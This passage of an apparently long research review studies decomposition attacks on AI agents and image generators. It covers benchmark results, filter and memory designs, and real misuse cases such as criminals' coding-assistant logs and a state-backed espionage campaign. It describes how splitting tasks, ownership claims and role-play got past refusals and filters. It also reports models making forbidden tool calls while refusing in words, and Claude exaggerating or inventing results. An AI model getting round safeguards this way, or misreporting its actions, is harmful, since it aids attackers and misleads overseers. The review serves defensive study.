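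Finally, the records are in different places. Dai and colleagues write that evidence of risk may lie in earlier requests, tool results and changes to the environment. In an office like the one in DecompBench, the changes are spread over several services. The calendar holds the five reservations, but whether a training day is real may be clear only from the staff messages. Someone who oversees one service would see a few routine entries. The company that provides the model has the conversations and the tool results in them, but if the conversations are separate, it first has to find out that they belong together.

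Access to tools can also lead a model to carry out a harmful request that it would refuse in chat, even when nobody has split the request. Much safety training teaches models to refuse in words, and this doesn't always carry over to their actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of the same harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Fixed rules determined whether a tool call was forbidden. Of the requests that a model refused in plain chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden call once the model had tools.

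Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe, so its low rate doesn't reflect caution. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the wording.

Gupta and colleagues then measured a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were present. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. Restoring the signal to its level in plain chat eliminated between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model made no call at all. The weaker signal seems to be part of the cause, but for most models it explains only a minority of the unsafe calls.

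Larger models have the same problem to some extent. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found sessions in which a model made the forbidden call but refused the request in its final message. All six models did this even when told to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, in 219 of roughly 5,800 such runs.

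A refusal rate based on text alone can therefore make an agent look safer than it is. This problem affects DecompBench less because the researchers also inspected the office. The six agents that refused most whole tasks completed at most 2.8% of them, so their refusals largely held.

### When the agent can see the earlier requests

In DecompBench, the agent never sees two subtasks in the same conversation. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks spread over several messages in one conversation. Its benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, has 365 harmful tasks, nearly all from existing collections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each task as a series of two to seven messages, averaging 3.19, and the researchers reviewed every series. The agents could use a file system, a web browser, a database, the note-taking service Notion and a command line.

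All six models that Li and colleagues tested did worse when the task was spread over several messages, but the change was smaller than in DecompBench. The average refusal rate fell from 33% to 15%, and the average attack success rate rose by 16 percentage points.

| Model | Refused, one message | Refused, several messages | Completed, one message | Completed, several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
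| GPT-5.2 | 66.3% | 50.4% | 25.5% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | 15.4% | 44.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 34.0% | 7.7% | 55.1% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 6.0% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| Seed 1.6 | 21.9% | 9.6% | 63.3% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.1% | 1.1% | 76.2% | 84.9% |

GPT-5.2 still refused half of the tasks in this form, whereas no agent in DecompBench refused more than 17% of the split tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of their own agents on MT-AgentRisk, and these agents had quite different refusal rates on the two benchmarks, so the gap isn't mainly due to the studies using different models.

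| Agent | DecompBench, whole | DecompBench, split | MT-AgentRisk, whole | MT-AgentRisk, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 54.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 20.3% | 7.4% |

The two safety-trained agents refused about half of the whole tasks in MT-AgentRisk and about nine in ten in DecompBench, probably because the tasks in MT-AgentRisk are less blatant. Refusals therefore have less room to fall in MT-AgentRisk when tasks are split. MT-AgentRisk is also less suitable for studying tasks that an agent would refuse whole, since the agents didn't refuse many of its whole tasks.

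The higher refusal rates for the split versions need another explanation. One possibility is that only 30.4% of the series in MT-AgentRisk are decompositions in the strict sense, with parts that each look harmless. In the other 69.6%, the harmful instruction is disguised but stays in one piece, so the agent can still come across it and refuse. The mix may not matter much, though. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues measured success rates of 69.4% for decompositions and 73.2% for disguised instructions, a difference within the margin of error.

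An open conversation may matter more, because an agent that can see the earlier messages has a chance to notice where they lead. *Magnet: Detecting Cross-Session AI Misuse* (*Magnet*, 2026) tests this more directly by comparing the same harmful goals in a single request, in several turns of one conversation, and in parts that each go to a new agent. Among the attacks that failed, the share that failed because of a refusal fell from the first setup to the second and again from the second to the third, as one would expect if agents make some use of the earlier messages. But they don't use them enough to be safe, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.8% of the tasks in MT-AgentRisk with the whole conversation in view.

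The two benchmarks' success rates are not comparable because they measure success differently. In DecompBench, a task counts as completed only if every checkpoint passes. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read the record of each session and decide whether the agent had completed the task, refused it or failed for technical reasons. Human reviewers checked a sample of about 300 sessions that GPT-4.1 had marked as complete and agreed with 94% of the verdicts. This check could not find completed tasks that GPT-4.1 had marked as refused or failed.

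### How far the results carry over

DecompBench's simulated office lacks many of the safeguards a real company would have, such as limits on what each account can do, required approval for some changes, and employees who may notice that a record looks wrong. An agent gets full marks if the office ends up in the harmful state, even if a real company would have stopped the attack or quickly noticed it. But some of the agents' failures came from unfamiliar commands, and a patient attacker could retry those steps. The success rate in a real company could therefore be higher or lower than in the benchmark.

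The results also depend on how GPT-4o split the tasks. It divided each task without seeing the agents' responses, whereas a human attacker could adapt to them. It may also have left out steps that a checkpoint requires, in which case no agent could have completed the task. Li and colleagues asked four specialists in testing AI systems to split 25 tasks each by hand. On those 100 tasks, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 39% to 93%. On another 100 tasks, split by a model, it rose from 44% to 88%. The tasks differ, so the five-point gap between 88% and 93% means little, but using a model to split tasks doesn't seem to exaggerate the danger.

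Four of the seven agents in DecompBench, including the strongest, had only one run. With 253 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 42.7% could be due to chance. The drop from GPT-5-mini's 68.3% to either of them is too large to be due to chance, as is the collapse in refusals for all six agents. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5 is among the seven, so the results don't show whether the improvement from older to newer models has continued.

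The uneven categories are a smaller concern. In the first version of DecompBench, tampering with audit records and financial crime together made up 46% of the tasks, and the other six categories made up between 6% and 13% each. But no category had consistently the highest or lowest success rate across the agents, so a different mix would probably not change the overall results much. A bigger problem is that the benchmark has no harmless tasks. An agent could score perfectly by refusing everything, and the benchmark would not measure how often it refuses harmless requests from ordinary users.

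Results from other experiments vary considerably between models. *Magnet* reports that splitting worked against many model families but barely raised the success rate for some models. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups*, a smaller study of five models, tested whether they still recognise a harmful request when its parts are in different files or when subordinate agents read those files. DeepSeek V3.2 was vulnerable in one arrangement with several agents, while Gemma 4 31B was vulnerable only when it worked alone. Qwen3.6-Plus was robust in all 11 conditions. In that study, however, one system eventually receives all the parts and can combine them, so a model has more information than it gets from the isolated subtasks of DecompBench.

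## How does filtering differ when an image is built up over several requests?

When a user builds up a picture over several requests, the input filter checks each message before the generator's memory combines it with the earlier ones. In the lighthouse example, the filter checks a message about a small boat, but the image model receives a description of the whole scene.

The developer can also check the combined description just before the image model receives it, and later the finished picture. In an experiment that compared message filters with picture filters, the picture filters stopped more attacks, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded.

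### What each kind of memory passes on

A buffer passes on the whole conversation, so it loses nothing, but the text grows with each request and the relevant details become harder to pick out. A summary is shorter and reads more like an ordinary image prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 used a summary. A retrieval memory passes on only the closest matches to the new message, five in the version they tested. When the user asks for a boat, it might fetch a message about the sea and leave out one about night.

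To measure how much each type of memory preserves, the researchers switched off the filters, spread descriptions over several messages and compared what the memory passed on with the original. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.8 means roughly the same meaning. On a set of 30 descriptions, the buffer scored 0.88, retrieval 0.80 and the summary 0.76. On another set of 100, the summary scored 0.82 and retrieval 0.65, so neither the summary nor retrieval is always more faithful than the other.

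A memory that loses details of earlier requests gives some accidental protection. Some attacks in the study failed because repeated summarising had toned the request down until the picture was no longer forbidden. But the same loss would frustrate an honest user whose lighthouse scene keeps changing from night back to daylight, so developers have good reason to reduce it.

Newer generators also depend less on a written description. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator that is part of the chat model itself and can take pictures as input. When a user edits an existing picture, much of what they have requested so far is in the picture and not in any text, so a filter has to consider the picture and the new instruction together.

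### Text filters and image filters compared

Outsiders can't switch a commercial product's filters on and off, so Zhao and colleagues built a simulated image service that combined an open image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, with a choice of memories and filters. An automated attacker spread each forbidden description over several messages, and ChatGPT-4o judged whether the resulting picture was unsafe.

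With OpenAI's public moderation tools checking both the messages and the pictures, the attack success rate was 32.3% on a set of 100 descriptions, 28.7% on a set of 30 and 26.8% on a set of 1,000. The best single-prompt jailbreaks reached 12.3%, 16.7% and 9.2% on the same sets. Extra messages alone were not enough. A multi-turn method adapted from attacks on chatbots reached only 4.7%, 5.3% and 2.4%, less than the best single-prompt method on each set.

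The researchers then varied the filters.

| Filters in use | Average attack success rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (3 filters) | 45.3% | 40.0% and 48.7% |
| Images only (6 filters) | 34.6% | 22.7% and 42.3% |
| Text and images (7 combinations) | 33.6% | 28.7% and 43.7% |

The paper doesn't specify which descriptions this comparison used. But the row for OpenAI's two tools matches the main result for the set of 30 to the last decimal, so the whole comparison probably used those 30. With so few descriptions, the margin of error for a single filter could be as large as 17 percentage points either way. One image classifier let 36.0% of attacks succeed alone and 43.7% with a text filter added. An extra filter should not help the attacker, so this difference is most likely noise.

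The advantage of image filters over text filters is more credible, because it is an average over several filters and four of the six image filters did better than the best text filter. It is also easy to explain, since each message contains only a little of the forbidden content while the picture contains all of it.

It is harder to tell whether a text filter adds anything to an image filter. The averages suggest a gain of one point, but the comparison is uneven because two of the six image filters were not in any of the combinations. Among the four that were, adding a text filter lowers the average from about 36.6% to 33.6%, which is still within the noise.

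The choice of image filter made a much larger difference. Attacks succeeded 22.7% of the time against LlavaGuard, a guard model that interprets pictures using a language model. This was the lowest rate for any filter. The rate was 41.3% against LlamaGuard, a guard model of the same general type. The study didn't test LlavaGuard combined with a text filter, which would be the strongest defence available from these filters.

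The results by type of memory are inconsistent. When the researchers sent the attack messages a second time, the success rates on the set of 100 were 28.0% with a summary, 26.3% with a buffer and 18.7% with retrieval. On the set of 30, they were 25.7%, 21.3% and 18.0%. But for first attempts on the set of 30, the paper's text reports 40% with a buffer and 30% with a summary, which reverses the order of those two. The 40% also conflicts with the 28.7% that the paper reports elsewhere for a buffer on the same set.

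Zhao and colleagues conclude that better memory makes a system easier to attack. This is plausible, because a system can only draw a request it has preserved, but their figures support it only weakly. On the set of 30, retrieval preserved the meaning slightly better than the summary did, yet fewer attacks succeeded with retrieval.

All these rates depend on ChatGPT-4o's judgement. Three of the researchers checked it against their own labels and found that it recognised 93.7% of the unsafe pictures and never called a safe picture unsafe. This suggests the true success rates are slightly higher than reported. But the check included only pictures on which all three agreed, so it doesn't show how the model handles borderline cases.

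### Tests of commercial services

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, October 2024) reported the first large test of commercial services, covering GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers collected 150 forbidden requests that all four services refused when each was sent in a single message, then turned them into 1,070 sequences of smaller requests. Three people rated the results. By majority vote, the success rate was 27.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 32.5% for Gemini 1.5, 54.8% for GPT-4V and 62.3% for GPT-4o.

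These rates are per sequence, and each request had at least four sequences. In a sample of 50, the rates per request were higher, between 60% and 86%, while none of five single-prompt jailbreaks exceeded 14% on any service. The rate per request is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience.

Only 19.3% of the test cases involved pictures without words, and most of the others asked for a picture of a written slogan. The results therefore mainly show how the services of 2024 handled forbidden writing inside a picture, which a filter trained on violent or sexual scenes could easily miss. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the same results, and its rates were within about three points of the human ones for every service. This gives some support to later studies that rely on AI judges alone.

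In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tried their own method on three services and reported success rates of 48.0% for ChatGPT, 52.3% for Gemini and 56.7% for Grok. The best single-prompt method in the comparison reached 18.7% to 27.3%. Oddly, their method succeeded more often against these finished products than against a simulation that used two public moderation tools. One possible reason is that the products' image models follow instructions more faithfully than Stable Diffusion does. Another is that the researchers, who first developed their messages against the simulation, may have reused only those that worked there, which would make the rates too high. The paper doesn't specify whether they did this, or which set of descriptions they used.

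It is also uncertain which generator they tested in ChatGPT. The paper calls it DALL·E 3 with ChatGPT 5, but OpenAI had added a newer generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, before releasing GPT-5.

Lee, Cho and colleagues offer a fairer comparison between one request and several in *UniSAFE*, a benchmark from March 2026. They wrote 781 descriptions of forbidden pictures and turned each into several kinds of test, including a single text request and a series of four editing requests. Because the intended picture stays the same, a difference in the results should come from the form of the request.

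For Gemini 2.5, the success rate was 44.0% with a single request and 53.9% with four. For GPT-5, the rates were 26.4% and 31.3%, a gap only slightly larger than chance could produce with 781 cases. These increases are much smaller than in the other two studies, partly because Wang and colleagues kept only requests that every service refused whole, so their success rate started at zero. The requests in *UniSAFE* often succeeded in a single message, so splitting them had less room to raise the rate. Its four messages were also fixed in advance, while the attacker in Zhao and colleagues' study revised messages that a filter had blocked.

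The open models in *UniSAFE* showed the opposite pattern. All eight that could do both tests produced fewer forbidden pictures over four requests than in one, and their average rate fell from 60.2% to 37.4%. Lee and colleagues note that open models generate a picture whether or not the request is safe. Splitting the request therefore has no refusals to avoid, and each round of editing gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Editing mistakes probably also caused some attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to fail, in which case the small increases understate how much splitting helped against the filters.

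Three AI models judged the pictures in *UniSAFE*, and their average severity ratings correlated closely with those of three human raters (0.96, where 1 is perfect). Two of the judges belonged to the same model families as the commercial systems under test, which may have biased their ratings.

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image-editing services respond to the picture or only to the instruction. The test, run in November 2026, paired 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, with the same nine editing instructions. Google's editor refused 87.1% of the instructions with a harmful intent, and OpenAI's refused 81.6%. When an unsafe picture came with a neutral instruction, such as a request to improve the quality, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. When the instruction was harmful, the refusal rates for safe and unsafe pictures were within half a percentage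 point of each other.

This weakness matters for pictures that a user builds up over several requests, because the latest instruction may be neutral while the picture already contains harmful content. However, the study tested only single edits of uploaded pictures, and it recorded whether the service made the edit, not whether the result was harmful. Refusing a neutral edit can also be wrong, since a journalist may have good reason to brighten a war photograph. The same two editors already blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of the edits that Yang and colleagues considered acceptable.

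Both of these 2026 studies found that the commercial systems handled sexual content better than some other kinds. Across neutral, harmful and risk-reducing edits combined, Google's editor allowed 65.2% of edits to safe pictures in that category and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones, the largest gap for any category. Yang and colleagues suggest that this reflects the long history of research on detecting sexual images.

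### What the companies report

The September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists a "combined analysis of input images and prompts" to find malicious edits, which directly addresses the weakness in editing. The corresponding list for Images 2.0 did not include this check and described separate checks on the text, the input images and the output. OpenAI may have done some joint checking earlier without listing it.

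In OpenAI's results, the share of prompts that got a forbidden picture through the filters ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The rate for sexual content was 0.52%, and the filters blocked 89.1% of prompts in that category. They blocked only 21.9% of prompts across all categories, because most prompts led to a safe picture. The overall rate of forbidden pictures was 1.09%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

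The card gives no separate figure for pictures that users build up over several requests. The four independent studies don't fill this gap because they tested generators older than Images 2.5. OpenAI has since released a newer version, which has a separate card on the company's *Deployment safety* page. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 4, 2026) advertises "more control over editing rounds" and says that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one in 10,000 of those images came from an attempt to get a forbidden picture and 1% of those attempts succeeded, users would get about 4,000 forbidden pictures a week.

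### Checking the whole request before drawing it

One obvious remedy is to filter the memory's output before it is passed on. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a "memory scanner" that uses OpenAI's moderation tool. The attack success rate fell from 32.3% to 27.7% on the set of 100 descriptions and from 28.7% to 21.3% on the set of 30.

These gains are modest, given that the check receives the whole request. Zhao and colleagues explain that harmless fragments gathered into one list still don't state the forbidden concept outright. A filter trained on plainly worded requests may not recognise the concept from fragments, although the image model can still draw it.

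The paper also tests having a model caption the finished picture and a text filter check the caption. Attack success rose to 41.7% and 36.0% on the two sets when this check replaced the ordinary image filter. Using it alongside the image filter lowered the rates to 26.7% and 24.7%, about as much as the memory scanner did. The paper doesn't report a test of the scanner and the captions together.

Another idea was to flag unusual conversations using perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Requests split into fragments tend to score high, but so do ordinary conversations in which someone refines a picture step by step. At one threshold, the test flagged harmless conversations about as often as harmful ones. A higher threshold reduced the false alarms but missed more than 80% of the attacks.

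Wang and colleagues had reported far better results in 2024 with a defence that needs no extra filter. Their "think twice" instruction told the model to describe the picture it was about to make and decide whether it was safe. They tested the two halves of the instruction separately and together on 40 sequences that had previously succeeded against all four services.

| Instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
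|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture | 3% | 0% | 55% | 48% | 26% |
| Decide whether it is safe | 90% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 94% |
| Do both | 93% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

*Share of attacks stopped*

Nearly all of the protection came from asking the model to make a safety decision. The models evidently had the information they needed to refuse, and did so once prompted to consider it. Adding the description raised the average by only three points, or about one case in 40. The description did little by itself, and on GPT-4o it stopped none of the 40 attacks, although the paper's summary credits it with stopping up to 95%.

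The 97% figure probably overstates how well the defence would work in real use. Wang and colleagues wrote the attack sequences before they introduced the defence, so no attacker was trying to get around it. The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' study could respond to each refusal, which may partly explain why the defences there achieved so much less. The 2024 test also included no harmless requests. A model that refused every request would have scored 100%, and we can't tell from the test how close the four services came to refusing everything.

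*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) builds the same order of steps into a guard model called SafeGuard-VL, which it trains first to describe an unsafe picture in detail, then to identify the violation and refuse. SafeGuard-VL examines existing pictures, whereas the 2024 instruction applies before the model has drawn anything. Checking earlier avoids generating a picture that the service would have to block, but it relies on a description that only predicts what the picture will contain.

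### A finished picture and a changed environment

An output filter can check a picture without the requests that produced it. If a user asks for a scene with a lighthouse and a boat, the filter examines the same final image whether the user sent one message or ten, and whether the boat was requested first or last. If the image itself is forbidden, it contains all the evidence needed to block it, so a filter that misses it has failed to recognise the image's content.

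An agent may never produce an output of that kind. In the meeting room example, its last output is an ordinary reservation for one day, and only the calendar contains all five bookings. Even a check of the calendar would need a rule about how many days one person may book. DecompBench could detect a harmful end state because it listed in advance what each task was supposed to change, but an ordinary office has no such list for goals that an attacker hasn't revealed.

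An image service can also block a finished picture before it leaves the service, whereas an agent's tool calls take effect as soon as they run.

Better classifiers therefore help more with images than with the reservations, where a better classifier that checks each reservation separately would still approve all five. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, changing only the image filter lowered the attack success rate from 42.3% to 22.7%.

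The image service loses this advantage if the last step happens elsewhere. For example, someone might take a harmless picture from a well-guarded service and alter it with an unguarded model on their own computer. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt studied this possibility in 2024.

### Harm that isn't visible in the picture

A realistic picture of a flooded street is harmless in a film, but can cause panic if someone posts it as news during a storm. A portrait of a real person may be a birthday present they asked for or a fabrication they never agreed to, and the two pictures can be identical. An output filter can't tell them apart, however well it recognises what a picture shows.

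Such pictures resemble an agent's tool calls, because whether they do harm depends on facts outside the output. For these pictures, filtering the user's messages may even work better than filtering the output, which is the reverse of the usual case. The messages sometimes name the person or explain what the picture is for, while the picture shows neither its purpose nor whether the person consented. But a user can also upload a photograph without naming anyone, and any purpose they state may be false.

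The published success rates largely leave out this kind of harm. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' study received only a picture and the definition of a forbidden category, so it could count only what the picture showed. OpenAI warns that the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes without safeguards, but its results group fabricated or compromising pictures of real people with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and other cases. In that combined category, 1.64% of the test prompts produced a forbidden picture that passed every check. OpenAI gives no separate rate for pictures of people who didn't consent.

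OpenAI also labels its pictures with metadata about their origin and an invisible watermark. If a label survives and someone checks it, it can expose a false news picture as AI-generated. Labels do much less for a person shown in a degrading picture, which can humiliate them even if everyone knows it is artificial.

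## What has been seen outside the laboratory?

Cisco and Anthropic have both described real cases in which attackers split harmful work into harmless-looking parts. The clearest cases involve people who built malware or weapons software. But the attackers usually also lied about who they were or what the work was for, so it is hard to tell how much the splitting contributed. Neither company reports how often such attacks happen.

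### Logs from criminals' own machines

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex save a log of the user's prompts on their computer. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published findings from criminals' logs it had collected. The criminals had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The logs came from several companies' tools, including Cursor and Gemini, whereas a provider can see only how people use its own models.

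The tricks Talos found were simple. Many users claimed to own the system they were attacking. Others called the work a hacking competition or a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. Some wrote a blanket authorisation into files that the assistant reads in every session. Users also split risky work across sessions and files, a method Talos judged effective.

Mascellino's (2026) headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, emphasizes splitting, but Talos names ownership claims, not splitting, as one of the most common methods. Talos doesn't report how many logs it read or how many contained split tasks, so any ranking of the methods is only an impression.

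In one log, the model refused too late. A user with little knowledge of programming asked for a tool that floods a server with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network. The model built a basic version. It began to object when the user asked for changes that didn't fit the story and it emerged that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. These refusals still had some value, because the user needed the model's help to fix the tool and had to argue for it each time. The case resembles a decomposition attack because the evidence of the user's purpose arrived after the model had done the important part, but it isn't one in the strict sense, since a tool for flooding servers is suspect from the start.

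Another user tried at length to persuade the safeguarded model to look for flaws in apps that run inside Telegram, then gave up and switched to a model without safety restrictions, which did the work quickly. The resulting agent copied at least one app's database, with more than 1,300 users. Someone who can get an unrestricted model to do the whole job has no reason to split it up.

The clearest case of splitting in the Talos study is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins without human supervision. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents with different roles, and no agent had the full objective. Talos found almost no sign of refusals. It concluded that the operators had broken into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia.

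Talos calls this division of work the toolkit's "core evasion technique". But it is also a normal way to build a system of agents, and Talos says it lets the toolkit run unattended. The operators also worded their instructions neutrally, which is better evidence that they intended to evade. Because they used both methods, the case can't show what either would have achieved alone.

The safeguards in these logs were inconsistent, and Talos's conclusion that they accomplished little is somewhat stronger than its own cases support. Some models frequently asked for proof of authorisation, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website without written permission. In other sessions, models accepted the user's claim that "it's my own site".

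### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

The attackers' software divided each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software kept track of the attack and combined the results across sessions, so the agents could work without the wider context.

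Task splitting can't fully explain why Claude cooperated. Other parts of the same report describe Claude keeping track of operations over several days, sorting stolen data by its intelligence value and documenting the complete progress of the attack. Claude therefore had more than an isolated, harmless task. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences, and Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to persuading Claude.

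Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but doesn't specify which signals led to it or how long the campaign had been running. After detecting the campaign in mid-September 2025, the company spent ten days working out its extent and banning accounts. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's web announcement first gave the rate as thousands per second, then corrected the error.) The case shows that a provider can detect a large automated campaign from its overall pattern, but a small one may have no such pattern.

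Outside researchers doubted parts of the account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations could use to check whether the same attackers have targeted them. He also notes that critics found the AI's role unclear and that few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

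Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, raised a different objection. Quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time" when other users can't get the same cooperation. The figure probably comes from Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which is different from how often it complied with requests. Splitting could also explain part of the difference in cooperation, given how much it lowered refusals in DecompBench. But Anthropic's report includes none of the attackers' prompts, so outsiders can't check whether the separate tasks looked as harmless as the company says.

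### Later cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the closest real-world parallel to the benchmark results. An Iranian user with free accounts built spyware and fake login pages aimed at other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests. But the user also broke projects into individually benign web-development requests, and Anthropic writes that its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the work was spread over later, smaller sessions.

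This is in the same direction as DecompBench's results, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work. The open and divided requests also were not versions of the same tasks, so the comparison would be rough even with both rates.

In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed its full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

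### Deliberate splitting or ordinary use?

The formal definition of a decomposition attack doesn't require that the user split the task to avoid a filter, and many people simply work in steps. The user's reason still matters when interpreting an incident, because only splitting meant to avoid filters shows that attackers are adapting to them.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) presents two real cases as examples of decomposition. The first is the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025. The driver, a US soldier who shot himself just before the blast, had used ChatGPT while planning it. According to the paper, he asked about explosive targets, ammunition and the legality of fireworks rather than asking directly how to build a bomb. This matches the police account reported by Fortune (2025).

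Other accounts of the police evidence make the questions look much less innocent. According to the AI Incident Database, slides released by the police show him asking about explosives and how to detonate them. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) also describes questions about how to acquire and use explosive materials. TechSpot reports that he asked the questions over the course of an hour. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

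None of these accounts mentions an earlier refusal or an attempt to hide the purpose. He probably just asked each question as it came up. A filter could also flag a single question about detonating explosives, so the case is a poor example of harm that exists only when the questions are combined.

The second case comes from an OpenAI threat report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. According to Brown and colleagues, the applicants used language models for separate tasks such as writing cover letters and answering interview questions. This case fits the formal definition better because each request is harmless. But an honest applicant would make the same requests, since these tasks are part of applying for a job. Brown and colleagues say that the fraudsters evaded refusal, but nothing in their description suggests that anyone divided the work for that purpose.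 The applications were fraudulent because of the false identities, which a request for a cover letter need not reveal.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a similar case, in which a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes. The goods were probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic says that such requests "seem individually mundane", but the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A filter that checked one of the requests for a quote would have missed this purpose, but a reviewer who saw the whole account could have used the briefings to interpret the rest.

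### Image generators

There is much less public evidence of people building forbidden pictures step by step. Anthropic's 2026 report mentions generated images only in passing. In one case, the operator of a fake-news campaign in Bangladesh had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts, probably for another company's generator. In another, a network of deceptive dating apps used an image-editing model to make profile pictures. Anthropic doesn't describe either operation as building a picture over several requests to get past a filter.

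These sources are also unlikely to include such cases, because Claude doesn't generate images and Talos studied coding assistants. The companies that run image generators are better placed to find them, but OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 reports test results, not incidents. Outsiders can't easily tell from a forged picture online whether its maker needed one request or several. The evidence that this kind of misuse works therefore comes mainly from experiments like those of Zhao and colleagues.

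### Why the incidents don't give a rate

Talos could read only the logs of people careless enough to expose them, and such people may favour simpler methods than careful attackers do. Anthropic's cases come from users it caught, and it chose which cases to publish. It says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

A larger set of cases has some of the same limits. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail, and classifies their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

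The catalogue has no category for using AI to coordinate the stages of an attack, so Guru and colleagues' figures can't show how many of the 832 users split their tasks. By the catalogue's count, the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many, but the researchers gave the campaign the highest possible risk score because of how it chained its techniques together. The share of users they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

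Known cases could greatly understate how many attackers split their tasks, because those who do may be harder to catch. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a service, and 100 of them split their tasks. If the provider catches half of those who ask openly but only 5% of those who split, it will catch 450 of the first group and five of the second. Splitting would then account for about 1% of the known cases, although 10% of the attackers did it. Published reports may also overstate splitting, because companies prefer to describe unusual and elaborate operations. Without knowing the size of either effect, nobody can tell from these reports whether splitting is more or less common than it appears.

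## Can a monitor that reads the whole session catch the harm in time?

A monitor that reads the whole session sees every part of a split task, so it can catch harm that a filter on single messages would miss. Pramod and colleagues ran the most detailed test of such monitors on split tasks. The better monitors raised an alarm in over 90% of harmful sessions, nearly always before the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. But most alarms came before the agent had done anything harmful, and the monitors also flagged about one in ten harmless sessions, which is far too many for a service where attacks are rare.

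### The test sessions

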